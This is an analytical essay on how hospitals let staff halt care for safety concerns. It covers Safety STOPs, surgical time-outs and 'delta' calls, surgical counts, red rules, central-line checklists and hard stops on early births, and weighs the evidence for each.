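The Maine hospital copied PeaceHealth's program, starting in its emergency department. *A Safety Program in a Tertiary Care Center Emergency Department* (McMaster, 2021) describes the four-week trial in October 2020. Staff called eight Safety STOPs and filed 108 ordinary safety reports, up from 67 in the same period a year earlier. McMaster calls the increase in reports statistically significant, but the test compares the number of Safety STOPs in the two years, which was bound to rise because the program didn't exist in 2019. The increase in ordinary reports looks too large to be chance, though the pandemic and the staff training could both have contributed.

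The trial didn't change the staff's overall opinion of how management responds to safety events. Their agreement that safety was a top priority for management did rise, from 3.06 to 4.11 on a five-point scale, but only 56 people answered the two surveys in total. The clearest improvement was that responders interviewed staff on the spot. Before the program, the hospital interviewed them two to four weeks after an incident, when they had probably forgotten a good deal.

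The hospital then extended the program to all departments, and staff had called 95 Safety STOPs by February 10, 2021. Two administrators soon complained that calls at night were inconvenient, so the hospital changed the rule to have the house manager phone them only when a problem needs an immediate response. This may be sensible, since an administrator can do little at 3 a.m. about a problem that can wait. But it also means that within four months the hospital had begun to excuse managers from some of the calls in a program meant to prove management's commitment.

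McMaster also cites PeaceHealth's own finding that serious safety events fell from 3.0 to 1.5 per 10,000 patient days over 12 months. Like Virginia Mason's figures, this finding comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Rates this low can also change a lot by chance in a small hospital.

In Kaiser Permanente's radiology department in South San Francisco, a technologist who sees a risk or a departure from the agreed procedure stops the process and then fills out a short form, which the department's own team of managers and union members reviews. *Safe to Speak Up?* (Hank, 2013), an article in a magazine for Kaiser's managers and unionized staff, reports that staff had filled out more than 250 forms since April 2012 and that "significant events", such as scanning the wrong body part or repeating a scan unnecessarily, fell by half from the previous year. The article doesn't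 give the number of events, so the drop may reflect only a few.

This arrangement suits radiology because the technologist operates the machine and can decline to take a scan without an executive having to come. The department does hundreds of thousands of scans a year, so she would rarely need to fill out a form. But Donna Haynes, a technologist who helped lead the team, says the staff needed permission to slow down when there was pressure to keep patients moving.

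Rank still made staff hesitant to report mistakes. Kaiser's nearby cancer center, which invented the form, once gave a patient a printout with another patient's personal details. A physician had made the mistake, though everyone assumed it was a medical assistant. The staff weren't sure they should write up a physician, and did so only after the physicians told them to.

Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital in Boston has the most direct rule about halting work. Its *Stop the Line process designed to protect patients* says that all employees, medical staff, students and volunteers have the authority and responsibility to intervene, and that the hospital expects whoever is providing the care to stop immediately and respond. The policy used to be called the "Chain of Command Process". In a chain of command, the work may well continue while a junior person takes her concern upward, whereas under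 the new rule it should stop first. She can also use a route set out for her role if she needs support. The rule's weakness is that the first person who has to obey is the one she is challenging, and the chemotherapy physician at Virginia Mason, who would have been that person, refused twice.

### Whether the concern was upheld

None of these programs reports how often work stopped after a call or how often the caller was right. The closest thing to a figure comes from Maine, where McMaster mentions one employee who called a Safety STOP and got a negative response from an administrator. Employees who were treated badly and kept quiet wouldn't be counted, though one complaint in roughly 95 calls would otherwise be a good record. The hospital's executives counseled the administrator and, oddly, the employee too. Even if that conversation was kind, other staff may have concluded that calling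 a Safety STOP could lead to a talk with an executive. The hospital's president has since begun sending a thank-you card to everyone who calls one.

The individual cases that hospitals publish are not a fair sample either, because hospitals like to celebrate good catches. The chemotherapy nurse was right about the tests, and the two stops that Houston Methodist praised both involved a real mismatch. A junior nurse also needs to know what happens to people whose pauses turn up nothing. A hospital could find out by recording on its form whether the work stopped and whether the concern proved correct, and then checking how it treated the callers who were wrong.

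## Halting an operation in the operating room

Surgical teams take a scheduled time-out at a convenient moment, when the patient is asleep but the surgeon has not made the first incision. Some hospitals also let anyone in the room call an unscheduled halt during the operation. This can happen at any point, and often requires a surgeon to stop with both hands in the wound.

### The time-out

The Joint Commission made the time-out part of its Universal Protocol for American hospitals in 2003, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a checklist version worldwide in 2008. Under the WHO's minimum standard, as *No signs of check-list fatigue* describes it, the team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient, the procedure and the site, and check that any critical images are available. The surgeons, anesthesia staff and nurses then each say what they think could go wrong, and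 the team hears how long the operation should take. This typically takes less than two minutes.

Berlinger and Dietz (2016) explain in *Time-out* that one purpose of the time-out is to help nurses, students and resident physicians speak up in a room where challenging a superior is hard. They add that senior surgeons' behavior is often a factor when time-outs fail.

Teams vary in how thoroughly they conduct the time-out. Observers at three Swiss hospitals saw one in 366 of 371 operations, but one hospital required the team to cover eleven items and the others required only two or three. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* reports that surgical staff in Zhongshan, China, scored 76 percent on a test of their knowledge of the procedure, but their rate of carrying it out was only 45 percent. One of the nurses surveyed by Sirevåg, Tjoflåt and Hansen (2023),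 in *Expanding the non-technical skills vocabulary of operating room nurses*, had taken part in the wrong operation on a patient after a poorly run time-out.

### Calling a delta

Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in South Florida, uses the code word "delta" for an unscheduled halt. In late 2007, it began training its surgical teams in methods from aviation. *Surgical Team Debriefing and Follow-Up* (Marks, Loskove and colleagues, 2014) explains that the time-out at Memorial ends with a reminder to speak up and to "use the word 'delta!' anytime a full stop is needed." If the surgeon forgets the reminder, anyone else can ask for it.

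Any member of the team can call a delta during the operation. Everyone stops talking and any unnecessary activity, and turns the music down, according to OR Manager's *Adopting a ‘no interruption zone’ for patient safety* (2013). The team has to assess the problem before continuing. Memorial's published description doesn't cover who decides that the problem is settled. In practice, the surgeon probably decides, since nobody else can resume the operation.

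Memorial's rule that all action ceases can't be meant literally, because the anesthesiologist has to keep the patient asleep and breathing, and somebody has to keep pressure on a bleeding vessel. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) has better wording for such stops in guidance published by the safety organization ECRI. Staff halt the care in question "while protecting the patient or employee from harm." During the Mayo Clinic's pause before closing a wound, surgeons must stop everything except exploring the wound for lost items, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Beyond the Count* (2009).

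A code word can stop an operation when an ordinary warning does not. During a cesarean section at Memorial, a nurse counting sponges announced that one was missing, and nobody listened. She said it again, and the surgeons went on closing. Then she said "Delta," and they all stopped and looked up. The sponge was in the specimen bucket with the placenta. The surgeons could treat her first two announcements as something to deal with later, but everyone in the room had already agreed on what they had to do when someone said "Delta."

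Staff still have to be willing to call a delta. At 6:30 one morning, a Memorial anesthesiologist arrived to find three agitated nurses and an operation that had lasted about 22 hours so far. The staff worried that the surgeon was tired and that the patient had been in one position under anesthesia for too long. The anesthesiologist called a delta and asked whether the surgeon needed extra help, another surgeon or more equipment. The surgeon took it well, the team assessed and repositioned the patient, and the operation ended soon afterwards.

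Marks and colleagues don't mention any of the nurses calling a delta during the night, though all of them had the authority. Even the anesthesiologist, a senior physician, described having to summon courage. Memorial responded by requiring an automatic delta after eight hours of surgery. This was a sensible change because nobody has to be brave enough to call a scheduled halt.

### No safe place to stop

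Surgery seldom has an equivalent of Toyota's fixed stopping position when somebody needs to stop. Operations have natural breaks between subtasks, but an emergency is unlikely to coincide with one. When an emergency occurs, the team has to stop the planned work and immediately respond to it.

Day and Paige (2019), in *Good Catch in the Operating Room*, discuss the case of a woman having spinal surgery. Halfway through, the anesthesiologist told the surgeon that the patient's blood pressure was falling. The surgeon saw no unusual bleeding and continued. A few minutes later, the pressure was still falling despite intravenous fluids. The anesthesiologist said she thought the situation was unsafe and that they should stop and find out what was wrong.

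This time the surgeon stopped. He found that the blade of his cutting tool had broken, and the team discovered that it had torn an artery and the patient was bleeding into her pelvis. A vascular surgeon repaired the damage, and she recovered. If the team had done nothing but stop when the anesthesiologist spoke, the patient would have kept bleeding.

The anesthesiologist had followed what hospital trainers call the two-challenge rule. A person with a safety concern raises it at least twice, and the colleague must acknowledge it. Trainers also teach set phrases, such as "I am concerned" or "this is a safety issue," so that the team knows someone wants to stop the line. If the surgeon still refuses, the person takes the concern to someone with more authority.

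That step may take too long to save the patient. In another case at Memorial, a woman needed a tracheostomy, in which the surgeon places a breathing tube through the neck. The team expected it to take 30 minutes, but her anatomy was difficult. After 90 minutes the surgeon inserted a tube, but the anesthesiologists saw no sign that she was getting air. Three of them asked him to remove it so they could put one through her mouth instead, but he insisted that it was in her windpipe.

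The anesthesiologists and nurses called a delta several times, but the surgeon wouldn't take his hands away. The patient's heart stopped for lack of oxygen. Finally, one of the anesthesiologists reached into the wound with an unsterile hand and pulled the surgeon's hands out. The team got a tube through her mouth but couldn't revive her.

Three of the people the surgeon ignored were physicians, so rank can't be the whole explanation. Marks and colleagues blame tunnel vision, meaning he concentrated so hard on one problem that he no longer took in anything else. A code word is supposed to interrupt that concentration, but here it failed. Memorial's director of medical affairs counseled the surgeon afterwards, and staff have since felt able to go up the chain of command quickly when someone ignores a delta. That might help in another 22-hour operation, but an ignored delta still doesn't stop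 the surgery, whereas Toyota's line stops if nobody answers a pull on the cord. This patient probably needed a rule that let the anesthesiologists take over as soon as the surgeon refused.

### How surgeons respond to nurses

*Silence, power and communication in the operating room* (Gardezi, Lingard and colleagues, 2009) drew on observations of just over 700 operations at three Toronto hospitals between 2005 and 2007. In one operation, the team was ready to begin and the anesthesiologist was chatting with the surgeon. The circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and keeps the records, quietly asked for the surgical pause, another name for the time-out. The scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments, repeated the request just as quietly. A resident also said "pause", but the surgeon paid no attention and the resident did not pursue it.

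The scrub nurse asked again, this time holding the scalpel, which got the surgeon's attention. The resident replied that they didn't know what they were going to do and might not do anything. The anesthesia staff mentioned allergies and antibiotics. "Oh good," the surgeon said, a little sarcastically, and asked whether they could start. The scrub nurse handed over the first instrument.

In the exchange the observers wrote down, nobody confirmed the patient's name, the procedure or the site, though a checklist might well have recorded the time-out as completed. The nurses had formal authority to hold the pause, but they got only a partial answer and a joke, and the surgeon mostly ignored them.

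The study gives examples of this but not how often it happened, because the observers were there to test a briefing held before surgery, and the researchers searched the observers' notes for silences only afterwards. The observations also predate the WHO checklist. Surgeons may behave better now that the time-out is routine, though the Norwegian nurses who answered Sirevåg and colleagues in 2020 still complained that some staff worked or talked through it.

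Telling nurses to speak louder may not solve the problem. Gardezi and colleagues found that nurses tended to repeat a question instead of raising their voices, and that those who were more insistent could be criticized for it. Surgeons described one nurse who was monitoring sterility as a "drill sergeant." The researchers noticed the same bias in their own notes, which called a nurse "agitated" when she had to ask a surgeon several times to change his gloves.

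Some nurses stop an operation more effectively by withholding the next instrument. One Norwegian nurse said that surgeons often weren't interested in pausing while she restored a sterile field, so she refused to give them instruments until she had finished. Another refused to give a heart surgeon his sutures because a piece of gauze was missing. He was grumpy, but he eventually found the gauze behind the patient's heart and later thanked her. Like the chemotherapy nurse at Virginia Mason, these nurses controlled something the physician needed. The Toronto scrub nurse had the scalpel and could have withheld it.

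Halting an operation probably takes experience. The 96 nurses in the Norwegian survey were volunteers who had worked in operating rooms for an average of 24 years after their specialist training. Even so, one of them was fed up with colleagues who became more popular than she was by letting surgeons ignore the rules on masks and hand hygiene, and a newcomer has more to lose from being unpopular.

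Surgeons may not realize this is happening. Berlinger and Dietz cite research in which surgeons rated their dealings with nurses more favorably than the nurses did. If asked, surgeons are therefore likely to overstate how free staff feel to halt an operation.

Asking staff whether they would speak up also has problems, because their answers show only what they expect to do. At Nebraska Medical Center, the share of operating room personnel who said they would speak up rose from 69 to 93 percent after teamwork training, according to Steve Harden of LifeWings, a company that advises hospitals on safety. A better measure would be how often staff call a halt and how often the surgeon obeys. Marks and colleagues, one of whom also worked for LifeWings, don't report either number for Memorial's deltas.

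### The surgical count

The best figures on interruptions to surgery come from the surgical count. Nurses and technicians count the sponges, needles and instruments before the operation, before the surgeon closes a cavity or begins to close the wound, and when the surgeon closes the skin. They should also count when one of them hands over to a colleague. If the counts don't match, an item may still be inside the patient.

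When a count doesn't match, the recommended response is for the surgeon to stop closing, remove enough stitches to look and feel inside the wound, and have the whole area X-rayed while other staff search the room. The patient shouldn't leave until the team has found the missing item. The nurse can point to the numbers, so she doesn't have to persuade anyone that her worry is reasonable.

For *The frequency and significance of discrepancies in the surgical count* (2008), Greenberg, Regenbogen and colleagues had physicians observe 148 elective operations. Staff did about 17 counts per operation, which together took nearly nine minutes. In 19 operations, or one in eight, at least one count disagreed with the one before. The observers recorded 29 mismatches, which took an average of 13 minutes each to resolve. In 59 percent of them, an item was misplaced. Most of the others were paperwork errors.

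A misplaced item is usually outside the patient, such as on the floor, in the trash or among the drapes. In Pennsylvania in 2008, X-rays taken after a count mismatch showed an item in 24 reported cases and nothing in 1,123. In a study of 153,263 operations at a large academic center, 17 of 1,062 mismatches, or 1.6 percent, involved an object inside the patient.

Newer figures from University of Michigan Health are similar. *The count was right — until it wasn't* (Ponnaluri-Wears, 2026) reports that surgical teams there ordered 1,537 X-rays for possible lost items between August 2021 and June 2025, or 64 for every 10,000 procedures. About two thirds followed a mismatch or an unreliable first count, and the rest were precautions. The X-rays revealed 40 items that nobody had known were there, or 2.6 for every 100 X-rays. Surgeons removed most of them before closing the skin.

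Mismatches in the 2008 study were about twenty times as common as X-rays at Michigan. The operations and hospitals differed, but the gap suggests that teams resolve most mismatches by searching and recounting. Neither study reports how often the surgeon stopped sewing during the search.

Staff at Michigan said surgeons were often reluctant to pause. The surgeons worried about infection, radiation and extra time under anesthesia, and they thought it was pointless to X-ray for needles that rarely show up. Many also said that in 99 percent of cases they didn't believe the missing item was in the patient. Ponnaluri-Wears puts the true figure closer to 97 percent.

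The difference between 99 and 97 percent can change the decision. Michigan estimates that each miscount that leads to an X-ray costs about $2,700, mostly for 49 extra minutes in the operating room. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory put the cost of leaving an item in a patient at about $166,000, including hospital care and legal expenses. By the break-even formula, the X-ray is worth its cost if the chance that the item is inside exceeds 1.6 percent. A surgeon who thinks the chance is 1 percent will want to carry on, but the actual rate is nearly 3 percent, so it is better to stop.

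These estimates are rough. The $166,000 is in 2009 dollars and leaves out the patient's suffering, so the real threshold could be lower. But it was also calculated as if every retained item led to another hospital stay and a legal claim. The 49 minutes come from comparing operations that had an X-ray with those that didn't, and miscounts are most common in heart surgery and other complex operations, which take longer anyway.

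The type of missing item matters more than any of this. X-rays at Michigan found 25 percent of missing sponges but only 2 percent of missing needles. Stopping for a sponge is clearly worthwhile, but the surgeons have a reasonable case against stopping for small needles, which are hard to see on an X-ray and probably do less harm. The sponge figure is high partly because Michigan has used an electronic system to back up its sponge count since 2010. The system reduces counting errors, so a mismatch is more likely to mean that a sponge really is missing, and surgeons have more reason to believe the nurse.

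Ponnaluri-Wears thinks that frequent miscounts, which raise false alarms, have made surgeons skeptical of the count and less willing to follow the policy. Nights and weekends, when fewer people are available to help, accounted for 18 percent of Michigan's operations but 46 percent of its incorrect counts. In a survey, 32 percent of nurses and technicians said they felt rushed when counting. A hospital that wants surgeons to stop for an incorrect count should therefore give staff enough time to count accurately.

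If a surgeon continues despite a warning, the patient may need a second operation. CRICO's *Retained Surgical Items* describes a case, assembled from several real malpractice claims, in which staff told the surgeon that a sponge was missing and he kept closing the incision. A later X-ray showed the sponge in the patient's abdomen.

More often, nobody sees a reason to stop. In one study of malpractice claims, the team had believed the count was correct for 88 percent of the items left in patients. Counting may still be useful, because if teams find most missing items when a count doesn't match, the items left behind will mainly be ones for which the count seemed correct.

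An Israeli study is more complete because it includes items that staff found in time. Susmallian, Barnea and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the important error of missing surgical items in an operated patient*, reviewed 559,910 operations at a private medical center and found 145 reports of missing items. In 120 of them, someone suspected the problem while the patient was still in the operating room, and the count did not match in 94 of those. The center's investigators credited nurses with preventing or limiting harm in 66 percent of the 145 cases and surgeons in 11 percent. They held surgeons mainly responsible for the loss in 70 percent.

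In 2017 the center began requiring two people to verify each count, a third person if their numbers differed, and imaging for missing items. Severe cases fell by 63 percent in the last two years of the study, while reports of missing items rose. There were only 21 severe cases in six years, so some of the decline could be due to chance.

Nationally, too, the number of reports is a poor guide to safety. The Joint Commission received 119 reports of retained objects in 2024, the most in five years, according to AORN's *Retained Surgical Items Reports on the Rise* (2025). But *Retained Surgical Item Incidence in the United States from 2016 to 2023*, which used insurance claims for 198.6 million operations, found that the rate fell from 1.63 to 1.08 per 10,000 operations. The study's overall rate implies about 3,300 cases a year among the patients it covered. The Joint Commission receives reports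 of so few cases that more candid reporting by hospitals could easily raise its total.

### Red rules and suspensions

Some hospitals try to make surgeons stop by declaring a few requirements to be red rules, which nobody may break. Anyone, whatever their rank, who sees a colleague break a red rule has the authority and the duty to stop the work. Managers must support the stop, however expensive or inconvenient it is. They then ask why the person broke the rule and judge the reason fairly.

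ISMP likes the idea of red rules but objects to how loosely some hospitals choose them. A red rule has to be one that everyone can and should follow every time. Scanning the bar code on every drug doesn't qualify in most hospitals, because scanners fail and emergencies happen. If a nurse had to stop work each time she couldn't scan a drug, she would either delay urgent treatment or learn to ignore the rule. ISMP also warns that staff can't remember a long list of red rules and may stop thinking about dangers that aren't on it.

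ISMP gives the time-out and the final sponge count as examples of possible red rules for surgery. Before the count could become a red rule, surgeons would have to agree that closing the wound when the count doesn't match is more dangerous than keeping it open while the team searches. That agreement seems essential, because a surgeon who has accepted the principle in a meeting will find it harder to argue with a nurse who applies it during an operation.

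Even these examples don't fit perfectly. ISMP's criteria rule out exceptions, although its definition allows them in rare or urgent situations. At Michigan, some emergency operations began before anyone could do a first count, so staff had nothing to compare the final count with. X-rays found two sponges in such cases. A workable rule might require either a matching count or an X-ray before the patient leaves.

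The Mayo Clinic displays its red rules in every operating room, and any team member can invoke one to stop the procedure. One rule requires two people to perform every count. After Mayo introduced these rules along with training, audits and a rapid review of each incident, the average time between retained items rose from 16 days to 69, and the improvement lasted two years. The red rules may have contributed, but Mayo changed too many things at once for anyone to say how much.

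Punishment is the other way to enforce a stop. In 2004 the Kaiser Foundation Hospital in San Francisco threatened to suspend everyone in the room if a surgeon skipped the time-out. Linda Groah, its chief nurse executive, said in *Kaiser hospital vows to enforce Universal Protocol* (2004) that the hospital hadn't yet had to suspend anyone, because "all the nonbelievers suddenly became believers."

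The threat of suspending the whole team gives a nurse a strong argument, because she can tell the surgeon that her own job is at stake. It also gives everyone in the room a reason to keep quiet if they skip the time-out. The absence of suspensions could therefore mean that teams were complying or that they were covering for one another, and Groah gave no audit results to show which.

Memorial suspended a cardiologist's right to perform procedures for not completing the teamwork training. The only consequence that Marks and colleagues mention for the surgeon who ignored repeated deltas while his patient died is counseling, though there may have been others that they didn't publish. Staff who knew only of these two outcomes might conclude that Memorial was stricter about completing the training than about obeying a delta.

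### Asking for doubts during the operation

A gentler approach is for the surgeon to stop and ask whether anyone is worried. Swiss researchers developed a briefing for this, called StOP?, which surgeons lead at least once during an operation. The surgeon asks everyone to come to the table and explains the current status (St), the next objectives (O) and any problems that might arise (P). The question mark stands for the team's questions and concerns. The briefing usually lasts 30 to 90 seconds.

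The surgeon chooses when to use StOP?, typically at a natural break before a critical phase or a change of plan. This makes it the closest thing in surgery to the safe stopping point on a factory line, and it lets a nurse ask a question without interrupting anyone.

The main StOP? study compared complications in the nine months before and the nine months after the briefing was introduced. It covered four Swiss hospitals between January 2015 and March 2018, according to *Noise in the operating room coincides with surgical difficulty*. The researchers linked the briefing to lower mortality, fewer unplanned reoperations and fewer prolonged hospital stays. However, the study had no control hospitals, so it is hard to rule out other improvements over the same period as the cause.

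StOP? seems to have improved the time-out as well. Observers who did not know the specific research question rated 154 time-outs before StOP? was introduced and 202 afterwards. The later time-outs were more complete, less rushed and less noisy, and the teams were more engaged. The researchers found no sign that adding another briefing made people tired of checklists.

Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, asked the rest of the team how well informed they had felt and whether they could have raised a question or an issue at any time without hesitation. The surveys covered 165 operations before the change and 206 after it, at three of the hospitals. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for the hospital, the type of access and the difficulty of the operation.

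| Role | Felt informed, before and after | Ease of speaking up, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical residents | 6.31, 6.35 | 6.07, 6.06 |
| Scrub technicians | 5.96, 6.10 | 5.91, 6.28 |
| Anesthesia staff | 4.83, 5.55 | 5.75, 6.09 |
| Circulating staff | 5.24, 5.80 | 5.81, 6.09 |

Speaking up became easier for everyone except the residents, who are training to be surgeons. The gains were modest, about a third of a point, and the scores were already high. Anesthesia and circulating staff felt much better informed, probably because they work further from the wound and see less of the surgeon's work. Being better informed may matter as much as the gain in confidence, because someone who doesn't know what the surgeon is trying to do can't easily tell whether it is going wrong.

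Almost everyone answered the questionnaire, and team members reported a briefing in 96 percent of the operations after the change, so the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts. But the surgeons had agreed to take part, and there was again no comparison group. Team members also reported only whether they could have spoken up, not whether they had a concern, whether they raised it or what the surgeon did next.

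Anesthesia and circulating staff found it harder to speak up in operations that the surgeon rated as more difficult, and the briefing didn't significantly change this. Mistakes are probably most likely in those operations, and the surgeon has the least attention to spare for a colleague's doubts.

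## Stops tied to a written rule: central lines and early births

Some hospitals let junior staff stop a senior colleague for breaking a specific rule that the hospital agreed on beforehand. A nurse who sees a doctor pick up a needle without washing his hands only has to point out a fact that both of them can check, rather than defend an opinion, such as that a surgeon is too tired to go on. The red rules in some operating rooms work this way, but there is more data on inserting central lines and scheduling births.

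A junior person who stops work on a hunch implies that she understands the situation better than her senior colleague, who may well know more than she does and may take the challenge as an insult. With a written rule, she only has to notice that a step is missing. Staff have already debated whether the step is worthwhile, at a time when no patient was waiting, so a doctor who still disagrees is disputing the rule rather than her judgment. Restarting is also simple, because he can continue once he has done the missing step, such as washing his hands.

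But a written rule covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. The nurses who watched a surgeon operate for 22 hours at Memorial had no rule to cite, because the hospital introduced its automatic delta only afterwards. If a hospital allowed stops only for listed violations, its staff would have no authority to call a stop in the most unusual cases, which may also be the most dangerous.

### The nurses at Johns Hopkins

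A central line is a thin tube that a doctor places in a large vein, often to give drugs or fluids. Bacteria that enter along the tube can cause a bloodstream infection, which may kill a patient who is already very ill. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes five changes that a 16-bed surgical intensive care unit (ICU) at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore made over nearly three years to try to end these infections.

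| Introduced | Change |
| --- | --- |
| February 1999 | Training in infection control, with a compulsory online course from October 2000 |
| June 1999 | A cart holding all the supplies, which doctors had been collecting from eight places |
| June 2001 | A daily question about whether each patient still needed the line |
| November 2001 | A checklist for the nurse to fill out during the insertion |
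| December 2001 | Authority for the nurse to stop an insertion that broke the rules |

For the first two weeks, nurses filled out the checklist without telling the doctors. The doctors followed every rule in 16 of 26 insertions, or 62 percent. In each of the other ten, the doctor skipped hand cleaning, sometimes along with another step. This was the most common violation, and a new nurse could spot it as easily as an experienced one.

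The unit's leaders then told the residents about the checklist and authorized nurses to stop an insertion, except in an emergency. If a resident wouldn't correct the violation, the nurse was to page the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. In the first month, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 insertions, or 32 percent. That is close to the 38 percent that had broken a rule during the secret observation, which suggests nurses challenged most of the violations they saw. The numbers are small, though, and an intervention may often have been a reminder rather than a full halt.

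The interventions remained necessary. Nurses completed 20 to 30 checklists every two weeks, and 15 to 25 percent of the checklists recorded a violation, probably because new residents kept rotating through the unit. That is roughly 80 to 200 violations a year in 16 beds. Virginia Mason had perhaps nine red alerts a month across the whole hospital, so a nurse with a checklist may have reason to challenge a doctor far more often than hospital-wide alert counts suggest.

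At first, nurses objected that it wasn't their job to police residents, and residents thought they would lose credibility and authority if nurses corrected them. The unit's leaders met with both groups and presented the checklist as a matter of patient safety and teamwork. Nurses later said they felt more comfortable intervening because the checklist had set an expectation, which made an unpleasant encounter with the doctor less likely. They may have said this to be polite, since their nurse manager was one of the researchers, but their explanation makes sense.

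A rule also spares the nurse from working out whether a stop is worthwhile. Berenholtz and colleagues put the extra cost of one infection at about $45,000. If making the doctor wash his hands takes a minute and costs $50, as in the earlier example of the nurse with the scan, the stop breaks even if it has about a one in 900 chance of preventing an infection. Most insertions with unwashed hands probably cause no infection, so a nurse who had to justify each stop by its result would nearly always seem to have been wrong.

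Infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days in the first quarter of 1998 to zero in the last quarter of 2002. A catheter day is one patient with a central line for one day. In a cardiac surgery ICU that received only the training, the rate fell from 5.7 to 1.6. Comparing only the first and last quarters is misleading, however, because the cardiac unit averaged 9.6 infections per 1,000 catheter days over the five years (167 infections in 17,383 catheter days), well above its rate in either quarter.

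The researchers' statistical model is more reliable because it uses every quarter. From early 1999, the infection rate fell by about 11 percent a quarter in the surgical ICU and by about 1 percent in the cardiac unit, a drop that could easily have been chance. The five changes together therefore seem to have worked. The improvement lasted, with only two infections between January 2003 and April 2004.

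It is much less clear how much the nurses' authority contributed. On the model's fitted line, the infection rate had already dropped by nearly three quarters when nurses received the authority in December 2001. But the line has only one bend, in early 1999, so it would spread a sudden improvement in 2002 over the whole period. The researchers acknowledge that the unit might have done as well without making all five changes. They estimate that the five changes together prevented up to 43 infections and eight deaths a year, but they seem to have assumed that the high rate of early 1998 would otherwise have continued.

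### The Michigan program

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on 103 ICUs, nearly all in Michigan, that adopted the Hopkins methods. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A median of zero means at least half the units had no infections in a quarter, which isn't unusual for a small ICU even when its underlying rate is above zero. The researchers estimated a 66 percent reduction using a model that allows for differences between hospitals.

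Staff in these units were supposed to stop any doctor who didn't follow the rules, except in an emergency. Pronovost and colleagues mention this in half a sentence, as one of several strategies, along with training, the cart, the checklist, daily discussion of whether to remove lines, and regular feedback on infection rates. The ICUs were also working to improve their general safety culture and prevent pneumonia.

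One change could have reduced infections even if no nurse had spoken up. At the start, only 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine, a skin disinfectant, in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 84 percent did. Doctors who had used a weaker disinfectant because nothing else was available could then use chlorhexidine without a nurse having to stop them.

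Nobody watched the insertions, so the study has no count of stops or violations. It also has no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 ICUs supplied no infection rate from before the program. Results were similar in the 53 ICUs with continuous data from the start, so the missing figures probably don't explain the fall in infection rates. The researchers say they couldn't evaluate the parts of the program separately.

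One of them, the Hopkins epidemiologist Sara Cosgrove, later went further, saying in Relias Media's *'Zero' heroes are those that speak up for safety* that the strongest predictor of clinical excellence was whether caregivers felt comfortable raising a problem. That may be true, but a unit where nurses speak freely probably also has good managers and enough staff, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if a badly run unit gave its nurses the same authority.

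### Matching Michigan in England

From April 2009 to March 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a program called Matching Michigan, which covered more than 200 ICUs. It succeeded by one measure, as the mean infection rate in adult units fell by 60 percent, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups at the end.

But the units joined in four successive groups, so those still waiting could be compared with those already in the program. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that the waiting units were reducing infections just as fast. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections picked up outside the ICU, which the program didn't target, were falling at the same pace. Without the staggered start, England would probably have credited the program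 with the whole 60 percent drop.

The program may still have done some good. The waiting units weren't a true control group, because they could hear about the methods and start early. English hospitals had also been promoting nearly the same procedures since 2007, and they began with half Michigan's infection rate, so they had less room to improve. Michigan's study couldn't have detected a similar background trend, because it had no waiting units for comparison.

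Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 ICUs and interviewed 98 staff to find out why the program had so little visible effect. Of the 17 units in the program, one transformed its practice, five strengthened efforts they had already begun, and 11 changed little. Only eight of the 17 understood that the checklist was meant to be used during the insertion, not for an audit afterwards, and only two consistently used it that way. As a result, nurses in most of these units did not have the checklist in hand when a doctor skipped a step.

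The senior doctors, called consultants in England, accounted for much of the difference. One junior doctor admitted to inserting central lines with gloves as the only protective clothing because a consultant did it that way and wouldn't allow anything else. Refusing would have made the rest of the day miserable. The unit had a written rule, but the consultant had the most power and didn't accept it, so a junior colleague who cited it would still have been challenging him personally.

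In the transformed unit, a young consultant had a senior nurse observe insertions at first, because a senior nurse would feel more confident, and encouraged her to interrupt. Consultants also had a nurse observe them, so junior staff could see that the rule applied to everyone. A nurse elsewhere said she could tell junior doctors to put on a gown and mask because the order came as much from the lead consultant as from the nurses.

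Agreement was harder to get when people doubted the rule itself. Some consultants refused to wear hats and masks because they thought the evidence was poor, and one said he certainly wouldn't ask his juniors to. Including a weakly supported requirement in a list can therefore give a skeptical doctor a reason to dismiss the requirements that matter most.

The transformed unit doesn't isolate the effect of authority either, because staff there had also just discovered that their infection rate was far higher than anyone realized, and the shock led them to make changes. One of the researchers had been the program's senior clinical lead, but the study is critical enough that this doesn't seem to have softened its conclusions.

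### Refusing to book an early birth

For more than 30 years, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has urged doctors not to deliver a baby before 39 weeks of pregnancy without a medical reason, according to NEJM Clinician. Babies born earlier are more likely to have trouble feeding or keeping warm, and more of them need intensive care. Doctors still scheduled many early births for convenience. A hospital can prevent this at booking, before labor begins, when a stop only moves the delivery to a later date.

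*Reduction in elective delivery at <39 weeks of gestation* (2010) compared three ways of enforcing the rule at 27 American hospitals. Some adopted a hard stop, under which hospital staff refused to book an elective birth before 39 weeks. Others adopted a soft stop, which left compliance to the doctors and referred exceptions to a committee of their peers. The rest only taught their staff about the risks.

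Across all 27 hospitals, elective births before 39 weeks fell from 9.6 percent of deliveries to 4.3 percent, and intensive care admissions of full-term babies fell by 16 percent. The hospitals with a hard stop improved most. According to *Strategies to Prevent Preterm Birth*, a later review, the decline in early elective births was statistically significant in the hard-stop and soft-stop groups but not in the group that used only teaching.

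This is better evidence for the authority itself than the central-line studies provide, because every hospital had an education campaign but only some could refuse a booking. However, the hospitals chose their own approaches, and their starting rates varied considerably. A hospital whose doctors already wanted to stop early births would have found it easier to adopt a hard stop, and might have improved under any policy.

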